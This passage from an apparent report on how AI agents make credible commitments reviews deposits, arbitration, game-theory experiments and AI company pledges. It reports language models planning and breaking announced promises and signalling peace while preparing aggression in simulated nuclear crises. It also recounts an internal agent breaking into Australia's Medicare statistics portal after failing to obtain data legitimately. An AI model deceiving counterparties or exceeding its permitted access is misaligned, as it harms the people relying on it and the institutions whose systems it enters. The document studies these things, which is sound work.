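The forfeited deposit must not go to the second hospital, which could then propose an even split and quietly return the money. Paying it to a charity would prevent this, but the agents could still record a $70,000 share and arrange a $20,000 refund on the side. The second hospital might also make a deposit that it would lose by accepting less than half. If both hospitals made their deposits at the same moment, neither could give way, like Schelling's two bargainers who sign final offers before either letter arrives.

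A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers), can hold the deposit instead of a person and release the money when it records that certain conditions have been met. Chan and colleagues note that one agent could write such a contract and another could check it, without any special technology for agents. In Schelling's example, the seller could pay the third party to cancel the buyer's bet, but if a smart contract has no provision for a waiver, there is nobody to persuade.

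The main limitation is that the program can act only on facts that reach it in digital form. It can check whether a payment arrived on the same blockchain, but not whether a box contains sterile gloves. Chan and colleagues point out that smart contracts don't work for agreements that depend on physical facts unless they have a reliable digital connection to the outside world. If a person or a sensor supplies the missing fact, the program's fairness depends on that source.

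A deposit can also bind a user to an agent's mistake. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent that misunderstands its user might commit money to something the user does not want. They also note that a user can escape some commitments, such as a change to the agent's weights, by shutting the agent down. Shutting it down would not recover a deposit that someone else holds.

### Who decides that an agent broke its word

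Somebody has to decide whether the sender loses its deposit. Friedman and Resnick considered forfeitable bonds for internet users but saw a drawback compared with entry fees, which was that bonds need a central authority to judge behaviour. Internet users often distrusted such authorities.

An arbitrator can easily check whether a hospital has kept a promise to pay $50,000 by Friday. If the second hospital has promised to treat the first fairly in future orders, the arbitrator, human or AI, would have to decide what counts as fair and would sometimes get it wrong. Suppose the arbitrator catches half of broken promises but also wrongly finds a breach in 10% of kept ones. Cheating then raises the chance of losing the deposit by only 40 percentage points, so the deposit must be $125,000 to offset a $50,000 gain from cheating. A hospital that keeps its word would lose an average of $12,500 to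 the arbitrator's mistakes, so it will not make the promise if doing so is worth less than that.

More exact wording reduces these mistakes but makes the promise easier to evade. A hospital that has promised only to pay $50,000 can pay it on time and then charge the other hospital $50,000 for storage. A deposit is most useful where a breach is easy to recognise, so the parties could use one to secure the payment and rely on reputation for fair treatment in matters that the contract doesn't mention.

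The arbitrator may also favour one side. If the depositor chooses and pays the arbitrator, the arbitrator may hesitate to rule against a customer. If the forfeited money goes to whoever reports a breach, people have a reason to make false reports.

### What an agent could spend as a sunk cost

An agent's operator could also sink a cost by paying a fee or by having the agent use thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a pointless calculation and publish the answer as proof. In the deterrence example, the resolved defender was willing to spend more this way than the unresolved one because being believed was worth more to it.

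In the glove negotiation, by contrast, being believed is worth more to the first hospital if it is lying. It gains $20,000 if it has no other offer and $10,000 if it does. A lying hospital would pay for any signal that an honest one would, so the second hospital learns nothing about the offer from seeing the first burn money. Patell and Guest found the same problem with using sunk costs to promise restraint.

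Spending reveals something about the principal. A hospital that burns $5,000 probably expects to gain more than that, or is rich enough not to mind, like the wealthy players in Friedman and Resnick's example. Burned computing is even harder to interpret, because it costs less for a firm with idle machines than for one that rents them. None of this shows whether the agent keeps its promises, since the hospital could pay the same fee for an honest agent or a dishonest one.

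An agent with a fixed computing budget for its task gives up some of its own work when it burns computing, so it comes closer to bearing a loss itself. But the amount it burns reflects how much work the operator assigned and how much computing the operator provided, and the operator can refill the budget without others seeing.

Spending on a lasting name is more useful, because the principal can lose what it bought. Friedman and Resnick cite earlier economists who suggested that new firms could earn trust by investing in firm-specific assets, such as advertising. A procurement firm that has spent $100,000 making its name known loses the value of that spending if cheating ruins the name. The money is a sunk cost once spent, but the risk of losing the name's value then gives the firm a reason to be honest.

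Accepting an inspection can work where a plain fee fails, because inspection is riskier for a sender with something to hide. Suppose an inspection costs $5,000 and exposes three-quarters of the hospitals that lie about having another offer. A hospital with a real offer pays $5,000 and gains $10,000. A lying hospital pays $5,000 for a one-in-four chance of gaining $20,000, so on average it breaks even.

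The inspector has to be competent and independent. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checking. One study they cite found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than others. If a certificate requires no real inspection, dishonest sites may have more reason to buy it than honest ones.

An operator could also change an agent's instructions the day after the inspection. Chan and colleagues leave open when a certificate should expire. A certificate about a fact, such as a written offer from another distributor, would stay useful as long as the offer stood.

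### Binding promises among more powerful systems

Writers on AI safety forums have discussed how AI systems much more capable than today's might make credible commitments if several of them held power and no court could control them. One idea is that the agents would read each other's code to learn what each would do. Current neural networks may be too opaque for that, and an agent could also hide a trap outside its own code before letting others read it.

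The systems might instead jointly build an arbiter, with far more computing power than any of them, to judge whether each meant what it said. It would be worth building only if the resulting agreements were worth more than it cost, and nobody knows how much more powerful it would have to be. Even small networks can be hard to interpret: biologists have mapped the 302 nerve cells of a small worm and still understand little of how they produce its behaviour. The worm may be a poor comparison, though, because the map shows which cells connect but not how strongly, whereas researchers know the connection strengths in an artificial network.

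Trust might also pass through intermediaries. If agents A and B share components that let them understand each other, and B and C have dealt with each other for years, B could vouch for A to C and for C to A. This works only if enough relationships overlap and B has no reason to mislead A or C.

A simple automatic device can make a threat clear because it is easier for outsiders to understand than the agent that installs it. But it may go off by mistake, as an automated nuclear system might. It also can't express a complicated bargain, and a clever agent may arrange its surroundings so that the device never triggers.

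A principal might also delegate to an agent whose aims differ from its own. A company could reward its manager for staying in a market regardless of profit, so that rivals expect the manager to stay when the owners would rather leave. One hospital could use an agent that cared only about getting $70,000. The same problem as before would remain, because the other hospital would need to know what the agent cared about and that the first hospital would not overrule it.

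Reputation remains a weak guide when the stakes increase over time, because a dishonest agent can act honestly until a large prize comes along. One reply is that if small acts of honesty persuade nobody, dishonest agents will stop bothering with them, and honesty in small matters will become better evidence again. Another is that the parties can divide a large bargain into many small ones. The glove contract that made lying so tempting, at fifty times the usual size, could be split into fifty contracts of the usual size, and a lie would not be profitable until about ten were left.

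Promises may be easier to make credible than threats, because the other side often has to help check the evidence. The second hospital would gladly inspect evidence that a promised payment is safe, but it may refuse to inspect evidence for a threat, since a threat has less force while it is in doubt. Refusing is riskier when the threat is backed by a deposit in a smart contract. The deposit is easy to check, and if the second hospital wrongly assumed that the contract was empty and held out for an even split, it would lose the $30,000 it could have had.

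## Experiments in which language models make and receive promises

A counterparty needs a log or a deposit only if it can't rely on an agent's promises alone. Researchers have begun to measure how reliable those promises are by having language models play games that economists designed for people, then comparing what the models announce with what they do. In these experiments, the models' reports of facts were more reliable than their announcements of what they would do, although the experiments' design may explain part of the difference.

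### Promises that the experimenters assigned

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from six companies, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played six one-round games for groups of three to five players. Each prompt set out the rules, told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced, and asked for its actual choice. The other players existed only in the prompt, and the experimenters calculated each payoff as if those players had kept their word.

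In one game, three fishermen share a lake and each catches between 0 and 5 fish. If they catch more than 9 in total, the lake collapses and they all get nothing. Otherwise each keeps his catch. Suppose the model has announced 2 fish and the other two players have announced 4 each:

| The model catches | Total catch | Lake | Model's payoff | Effect of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 8 | Survives | 0 | Breaks its word and helps only the others |
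| **1** | 9 | Survives | 1 | Breaks its word and helps everyone |
| **2** | 10 | Collapses | 0 | Keeps its word |
| **3, 4 or 5** | 11 to 13 | Collapses | 0 | Breaks its word and changes nothing |

Here the model can keep its promise only by destroying the lake. Catching 1 fish instead of the promised 2 counts as a breach but is hardly evidence of bad faith.

Public Goods, another of the six games, is closer to the case of the hospital that keeps the whole rebate. Three players have 5 tokens each and decide how many to put into a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally. If all three announce 5 and keep their word, each ends up with 7.5. If one of them puts in nothing instead, that player ends up with 10 and the other two with 5 each.

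On average, the models broke 56.6% of their announcements. In games with only two possible actions, they took more than 70% of the profitable breaches. Across all six games, they took 72.9% of the profitable breaches that left the group no worse off and 38.4% of those that hurt the group. Models differed widely. In Public Goods, Qwen3-30B never broke an announcement, while GPT-5 broke 83% of its own.

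A player who always contributes nothing would match GPT-5's 83%, because the experimenters tried all six possible announcements equally often and such a player contradicts five of them. A model that ignored its announcements would break them half the time in the three two-action games and five times in six in the other three, an average of 66.7%. GPT-5-mini broke exactly 66.7%. The average for all nine models is only ten points lower, so the announcement had a modest effect on what a typical model did.

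People also break promises that cost nothing to make when they gain by it. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, 88% of the senders who promised to cooperate didn't. The closest match here is the Diner's Dilemma, in which players split a restaurant bill equally and each does better by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order. When the models were assigned to announce the cheap dish, GPT-5 broke its word in all twelve scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in nine.

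Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the reasoning that accompanied each of 20,428 breaches. In half of them the reasoning never mentioned the announcement, and in another 4% it mentioned the announcement but did not acknowledge departing from it. GPT-5-mini's reasoning left out the announcement in 83% of its breaches, further evidence that this model ignored it. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 26%, and in one case the model broke its word after remarking that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules".

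A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how it reached its choice. Some companies filter the reasoning before release, and in one published example Qwen3-30B's reasoning favors keeping its promise but its recorded choice breaks it. Still, an operator who searched an agent's reasoning for signs of deceit would probably miss many broken promises. Comparing each promise with the agent's later actions would catch them.

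Some of the published examples also show models treating other players' announcements as facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of fish "already caught" when the others had only announced what they would catch, and Qwen3-30B made the same mistake. A few examples can't show how common this was, but an agent that believes every announcement is easy to cheat.

The design's main weakness is that no model chose to make its promise. A model may treat a promise it has written itself differently from one that a prompt attributes to it. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) describes two-player games in which 18 models write their own messages. In its example, a model has decided on action A but tells the other player that it has decided on B. The experimenters vary the payoffs, the timing of the message and whether the prompt warns against deception. Timing is worth varying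 because Charness's players coordinated far better when the sender wrote the note before choosing.

### Promises that the models chose to make

In a second study, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds, using GPT-5.2, Claude-Opus-4.6 or Llama-4-Maverick. Each round had three steps:

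1. Each agent wrote a private plan, stating the action it intended and what it would announce.
2. The agents made public announcements in turn, each seeing those before its own.
3. Each agent saw all the announcements and privately chose its action.

After each round, the agents saw what everyone had announced and done. They gave one another trust scores from 1 to 5, which appeared in the prompt for the next round's plan.

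The private plan makes it possible to separate planned breaches from changes of mind. An agent that plans to order the expensive dish, announces the cheap one and then follows its plan has planned its breach. An agent that plans and announces the cheap dish but orders the expensive one has changed its mind. When all five agents ran on the same model, the share of announcements they broke was as follows, with the share of those breaches that they had planned in brackets:

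| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude-Opus-4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's Dilemma** | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| **El Farol Bar** (going out pays only if fewer than half go) | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| **Tragedy of the Commons** (the lake) | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| **Volunteer's Dilemma** (someone must give up a small gain or all lose) | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
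| **Public Goods** | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| **Weakest Link** (the lowest effort sets everyone's reward) | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

The same model could be honest in one game and almost never honest in another, so a counterparty would learn little from a single figure for how often a model keeps its word.

Shi and colleagues emphasise that most breaches were planned. This holds in the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, but GPT-5.2 planned fewer than 5% of its breaches in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In that game, a player who has offered to volunteer has a reason to withdraw once someone else offers too. As a remedy, a lying cost like the one Kartik models would discourage planned breaches but not changes of mind. The evidence for planning is also limited, because the models wrote their plans on request and were asked for the action and the announcement separately, which may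 have suggested that the two could differ.

Changes in lying over repeated rounds varied by model and game. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents broke at least 90% of their announcements in every round. Claude-Opus-4.6 agents broke all of theirs in the first round, 6% in the second, and less than 30% in each round after that. In Public Goods, the share of announcements that GPT-5.2 agents broke fell from 97% to 5% over the ten rounds. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, it rose from 10% to about a third.

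More honest talk did not necessarily mean more cooperation. The Claude agents had mostly stopped announcing the cheap dish, but they kept ordering the expensive one and earned 2.00 each. They could have earned 3.00 each if they had all ordered the cheap dish.

The Llama agents did the reverse, announcing the expensive dish, ordering the cheap one and earning 2.99 each. An announcement that nearly always means its opposite is as informative as an honest one, as with the reversed signalling rule that Sawada and colleagues describe, so other agents could have learned to expect the opposite of what was announced. Instead, the Llama agents rated one another's trustworthiness at about 1 out of 5.

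Cheap-talk theory explains some of the differences between games. A promise to order the cheap dish fails both of Farrell and Rabin's tests, because a diner gains by ordering the expensive one whatever the others believe. In Weakest Link, each player earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own effort. If the others choose 5, a player earns 5 by matching them and 4 by choosing 4, so a player who announces 5 gains by keeping its word. A player who plans a low effort gains nothing by persuading the others to work harder, so it has no reason to lie. The Claude agents never lied, and they earned the maximum of 5.00 each. GPT-5.2 agents broke only 15% of their announcements but earned only 0.62.

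Mixing models in one group changed which agents gained. In the Diner's Dilemma, one Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 a round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the models reading the announcements differently. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, while the others ordered the expensive one regardless. When the Llama agent announced last, after hearing the other four, it earned even less, 0.23 among the GPT agents and −0.10 among the Claude agents.

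This explanation does not fit every result. Two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents earned 4.38 each, 2.85 more than the GPT agents. A gap in earnings also doesn't always mean that somebody has lost. In the El Farol Bar, a single Claude agent that announced first among four Llama agents earned 7.40 a round. The Llama agents earned about 0.04, but they had earned almost nothing when they played among themselves.

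In mixed groups, Claude and GPT-5.2 each earned 2.00. In the first round, about nine in ten of these agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they all truthfully announced the expensive dish, and their trust scores had risen from about 1.3 to about 4 as they came to trust one another to be honest about not cooperating.

The trust scores gave each agent a reputation within its group, but no agent could refuse to play with a cheat. In the Diner's Dilemma, the only way to punish one was to order the expensive dish, which GPT-5.2 agents did anyway. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 permanently stopped cooperating after one bad experience with a partner. They also cite Tewolde and colleagues, who found that repeated play sustains cooperation less well when partners change.

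### Reporting a number with a reason to exaggerate

Crawford and Sobel's theory concerns reports about facts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight language models in the role of the wards' agent, which knows how many gloves the hospital needs. In each trial, a model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a receiver one free message about it. The receiver wanted to match the number, and the sender wanted the receiver to choose a number that was higher by a stated margin. The models sent 39,569 messages.

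The table converts the margins into gloves and compares how much the messages revealed with the most they could reveal in equilibrium. A score of 100% means the message always identifies which of twenty equal bands contains the number, and 0% means it conveys nothing.

| Margin the sender wants | Most messages possible in theory | Information in theory | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
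| **1,500 pairs (1% of the range)** | 7 | 53% | 96% |
| **6,000 pairs (4%)** | 4 | 33% | 91% |
| **12,000 pairs (8%)** | 3 | 22% | 85% |
| **18,000 pairs (12%)** | 2 | 18% | 82% |

The models revealed less as the margin grew, as the theory predicts, but they always revealed far more than it allows. They stated the true number plus the margin instead of answering in broad bands such as "few" or "many". When the margin was 1% of the range, 99.5% of the reports were almost exactly that sum.

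Suppose the wards need 60,000 pairs and their agent wants 18,000 more. An agent that behaved like these models would report 78,000. A purchasing agent that knew this would subtract 18,000, so the wards' agent would gain nothing by exaggerating. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender would respond by exaggerating more. The language models did not exaggerate more, whether the prompt told them to maximise their own payoff or to be honest.

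Some of the models could have answered more strategically. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues also told them how many bands the theory predicts, models that reason at length before answering stated a correct band in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model, while the others almost never did.

The receiver in this experiment was a statistical procedure that learned which true number usually went with each stated one. The result therefore shows how much an informed receiver could learn, but not whether another language model would believe the message or allow for the exaggeration. The first version of the procedure misread answers that named a band, for example by treating "Interval 7" as the number 7. It scored GPT-5.5's messages as barely informative, although most of them stated the theory's bands exactly, and the researchers had to correct it.

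Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in both this experiment and the one-shot games. It reported numbers in a way that a receiver could decode almost perfectly, but broke 56.6% of the promises assigned to it. That fits the objection that training may shape what a model says more than what it does. However, the tasks also differ in other ways, since the model wrote its own reports but not its own promises.

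### Messages that make play steadier

Messages can also change what agents do without any sign that the agents believe them. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 pairs of agents on four openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair played one of four games for ten rounds, with each agent choosing A or B in every round. In half of the pairs, the agents first exchanged non-binding, one-sentence messages.

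Without messages, agents switched from their previous action 63.8% of the time. With messages, they switched 18.9% of the time. Messages also made it more common for both agents to choose A, which in all four games pays each of them more than if both choose B:

| Game | Incentives | Both chose A without messages | Both chose A with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | B pays more whatever the other does | 42% | 72% |
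| **Snowdrift** (the same structure as chicken) | It pays to do the opposite of the other | 48% | 75% |
| **Stag Hunt** | It pays to do the same as the other | 56% | 83% |
| **Harmony** | A pays more whatever the other does | 58% | 83% |

The prisoner's dilemma result is striking because costless promises should have no effect there. But the switching rate only compares each action with the agent's previous one. An agent that announced B in every round and always chose A would have a switching rate of zero, and so would a pair that broke every promise to cooperate.

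The agents also behaved oddly before they had messages. 91.5% of those running on Qwen and 83.2% of those running on Granite switched actions in every round, even in Harmony, where A is always better. Lorè and colleagues suggest that these models may tend to avoid repeating their latest answer. Any text that broke this habit would make play steadier, even if it carried no information about the partner.

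They tested this by replaying decisions with different text in place of the partner's message. One replacement was a set of irrelevant sentences, such as "The sky is blue." For Qwen, the real message cut the expected rate of switching by 12.9 percentage points, and the irrelevant text cut it by 7.4 points. For Falcon, the irrelevant text reduced switching about as much as the real message did, and for Granite it reduced switching more. Qwen's play was just as steady when the replay presented the agent's own message as its partner's.

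Other tests suggest that both the content and the source of the messages affected the models' play. When the replay presented the irrelevant sentences as the partner's message, play became less steady in all four models. Gemma's response also depended on the partner's last move. If the partner had just chosen B, a message announcing a selfish aim made Gemma's choices about 24 points steadier than a message about mutual benefit did. If the partner had just chosen A, the selfish message made them about 12 points less steady. This suggests that Gemma interpreted each message in light of the partner's record, but it doesn't show that Gemma believed the message.

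The rise in joint play of A is also hard to interpret. A was the cooperative action in every game, so the rise could reflect either more cooperation or a growing preference for the letter A. Swapping the letters in half the games would distinguish the two explanations.

### Threats between simulated nuclear powers

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied threats in simulated crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match. The options formed a ladder of 30 steps, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

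The models sometimes used this freedom to deceive, signalling peaceful intentions while preparing aggressive actions. They also looked for deception in their rivals. One model wrote that its rival's mismatched signals meant either deliberate deception or poor impulse control, and that it should assume deception.

The simulation also let the models develop reputations. Their memories of earlier turns faded, except for turns when the rival had gone far beyond its stated intentions. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one and notified only that model. A rival could mistake such an accident for a lie, so some models may have looked less honest than they were.

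Threats provoked further escalation more often than compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when each side found the other credible, contrary to what deterrence theorists would hope. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its rival or withdraw.

That last finding may explain the others. In the deterrence model, a threat is useful only because some challengers stay away when they expect a fight. If no challenger ever gives way, making a threat more believable achieves nothing, and a penalty for backing down only makes retreat harder.

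In some of the scenarios, backing down could lead allies to desert, which resembles an audience cost. But the models only read about these allies, whereas a real leader would have to deal with them after the crisis.

### Free messages and the price of a promise

In all of these experiments, models could not pay to send a message or put down a deposit to back it. The results therefore don't show whether language models find a costly signal more believable than a free one, as Quek's survey respondents did when the cost was high. Shi and colleagues propose testing penalties for broken announcements next.

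In the Diner's Dilemma, a penalty for breaking an announcement might not be enough on its own to make players cooperate. With five diners, a player gains 3.80 by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others do, so a penalty above 3.80 would hold any player to an announcement of the cheap dish. But it would not give anyone a reason to make that announcement. If four players had bound themselves to order the cheap dish, the fifth would earn 6.80 by truthfully announcing and ordering the expensive one, and only 3.00 by joining them.

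A contract that takes effect only if all five sign would solve this. If everyone signs, each player earns 3.00. If anyone refuses, nobody is bound, so they all order the expensive dish and each earns 2.00. Every player therefore does better by signing. An experiment could check whether models recognise this and whether they then keep the contract.

A test of whether models believe costly signals would have to be closer to Quek's games, in which some senders had high resolve and others did not. The experimenters would let senders pay to back their threats, then check whether receivers gave way more often when the sender had paid. They would also have to decide how receivers learn of the payment. If the prompt states that the sender has paid, the receiver has no reason to doubt it, whereas a purchasing agent would have to check such a claim for itself.

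### Instructions, wording and new models

The payoffs in these games are numbers in a prompt, and nothing that happens in a game affects the model afterwards. The prompts in both studies by Shi and colleagues also told the models to maximise their payout, so a model that broke a promise for a higher payoff was doing what the prompt asked. An operator might well give a purchasing agent the same instruction, so the results are relevant, but they don't show what the models would do if they were also told to keep their word.

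Small changes in the scenario sometimes reversed a result. Lorè and colleagues described their games in six ways, for instance as business or social interactions. Messages made play steadier in 71 of their 96 combinations of model, game and description, and less steady in five, all of which presented the game as a social or team interaction. In Payne's crisis games, Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to three-quarters. Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models playing a US–China crisis were more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

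Models also change quickly. The one-shot games used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by June 2026 Hasani Balyani and colleagues had tested the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Developers can change how a model behaves from one version to the next. Payne describes a 2025 study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which OpenAI's models cooperated so readily that hostile opponents exploited them. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish in every round when it played the Diner's Dilemma against copies of itself. The games differ, so the change may not come entirely from the models. A counterparty would need recent results for the same model under the same instructions, and the operator can change both the model and the instructions.

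## What has been observed of AI developers and deployed agents

The language models in those games lost nothing by breaking a promise. The companies that develop such models can lose customers, staff and political goodwill for breaking one, so their conduct is a test of whether the risk of such losses makes anyone keep a promise.

### Costly signals from AI companies

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, applied Quek's four kinds of cost to AI policy. They wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and argued that governments and companies competing over AI may misread one another's intentions. Steps that cost the sender something would reduce that risk. The summary published by CSET includes these examples:

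| Kind of cost | Example in AI policy |
|---|---|
| **Tied hands** | A public commitment to test AI models |
| **Sunk cost** | Large investments in testing facilities |
| **Installment cost** | Continuing checks on AI systems, or on how data centres use their chips |
| **Reducible cost** | Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret |

The summary defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will leave the sender worse off if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands and reducible costs better than the other two kinds of signal, whose costs the sender bears whether or not it backs down.

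One of the report's case studies compares OpenAI with Anthropic. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it also published a system card describing the model's risks. Researchers who wanted to understand those risks welcomed the card. The report found the card less successful as a broader signal that OpenAI cared about safety, because the company's release of ChatGPT four months earlier had seemed to push competitors into cutting corners. Anthropic delayed its own chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar one. The report treats the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost that made its commitment to safety more credible.

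Delaying Claude's release did not commit Anthropic to anything, since the company could release it and stop losing revenue at any time. Whether the delay revealed the company's type depends on whether a company that cared only about revenue would also have waited. Such a company might have waited if the product needed more work, or if it expected a reputation for caution to attract customers later. Outsiders could rule out the first explanation only if they knew Claude was ready.

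Anthropic did not always hold back models after that first delay. In the forum thread *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commenter reported that the company, when asked, said it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art and believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead when it came out. This is one person's account of a private answer, but anyone who took the first delay for a lasting policy was wrong. In April 2026, however, according to *The Deferral Trap*, the company published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected technology partners, because it judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release.

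Outsiders may also take a company's actions for a government's. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that played the board game Go better than any human. Chinese military researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional. A rival may have inferred something from AlphaGo that neither DeepMind nor Washington meant to convey.

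### A promise to pause, withdrawn

Anthropic made a more explicit promise in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASL-2, ASL-3 and so on), each with the safeguards needed for models of a certain capability. In the old text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its ability to follow the safety procedures.

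Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026), a critical article on an anonymous website, quotes the new policy's argument that a pause by one developer while others went ahead without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe". Under the new policy, Anthropic would pause only if its own leaders decided that two conditions were met. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has released one first.

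Anthropic (2026) said its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also done less than the company had hoped, and it might be unable to implement the safeguards for its highest levels alone. Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

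In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public "rather than being hard commitments", and grades its own progress. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances, which did not yet apply to the models it had in February. An audience can learn more from such reports than from the old policy, but it has fewer firm commitments to hold the company to.

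The person who led the rewrite had pushed for the change for about a year, and defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post concedes that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens, and that the company was responsible for this. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company, and had presented it as the explicit commitment for which outsiders should hold Anthropic accountable.

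Anthropic had also failed to keep an earlier promise. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that in 2023 the company committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, but in February 2026 it still described its higher levels as largely undefined.

Dropping its promise to pause may have hurt Anthropic even though its revenue kept rising afterward. Growth might have been faster if the company had kept its word, just as Eden might have been more popular if he had not backed down at Suez. Revenue also doesn't measure other losses, such as researchers who decide to work elsewhere or officials who give less weight to the company's next promise. Some of the penalty may fall on competitors. Mowshowitz reported that some critics now consider every lab's safety commitments worthless.

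The size of any penalty depends on who objects. Anthropic itself announced the change, so its audience could see it. Forum critics wanted to punish the company but probably buy little from it. A large business customer could do more damage but has no obvious reason to leave over a promise about future models.

Growth would also have made the promise harder to keep. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking it would cost a company $1 billion in lost trust and that a pause would cost a quarter of a year's revenue. At $2 billion in revenue, a pause costs $500 million, so keeping the promise is cheaper. At $20 billion, a pause costs $5 billion, so breaking the promise is cheaper. Patell and Guest describe this power shift problem between states.

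Anthropic said that it was rewriting the policy before it reached the higher levels, so it withdrew the promise before the promise was tested. A promise hardly ties the sender's hands if the sender can cancel it with an announcement. The reasons Anthropic gave also resemble the new information that reduced the penalty for backing down in the survey experiments. Outsiders can check some of these reasons, such as the difficulty of testing for biological danger, but not whether the company would have paused if the tests had given a clear answer.

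A developer can also pause without having promised to, as OpenAI did in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a co-author of *Decoding Intentions*, called the pause a positive sign. The article added that nothing guaranteed that OpenAI or Anthropic would take enough time before going further. Like Anthropic's delay of Claude, the pause did not commit the company to another.

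### The Medicare breach

A public can also hold a developer responsible for what its agent has done. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to obtain non-public data from an Australian health institute, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, that the agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings without a password. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

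Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs much of what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) covers the later hearing. In Australian time, the sequence was:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| **19 June** | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
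| **12 August at the latest** | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| **11 September** | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| **15 September** | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| **19 September** | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| **Late September** | The prime minister tells the public | About 100 |
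| **6 October** | An OpenAI executive appears before a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |

The Australian public did not know about the breach for more than three months. OpenAI may not have known either for up to 54 days. It then waited at least 29 days before writing to the agency's address for reporting security flaws. The government took another nine days to inform the prime minister's office, and officials had their own reasons to control the news. On 18 September the agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

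Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear at the hearing and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who apologised. Kwon said the company had wanted to establish more of the facts first, but had learned it was better to warn people early with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email.

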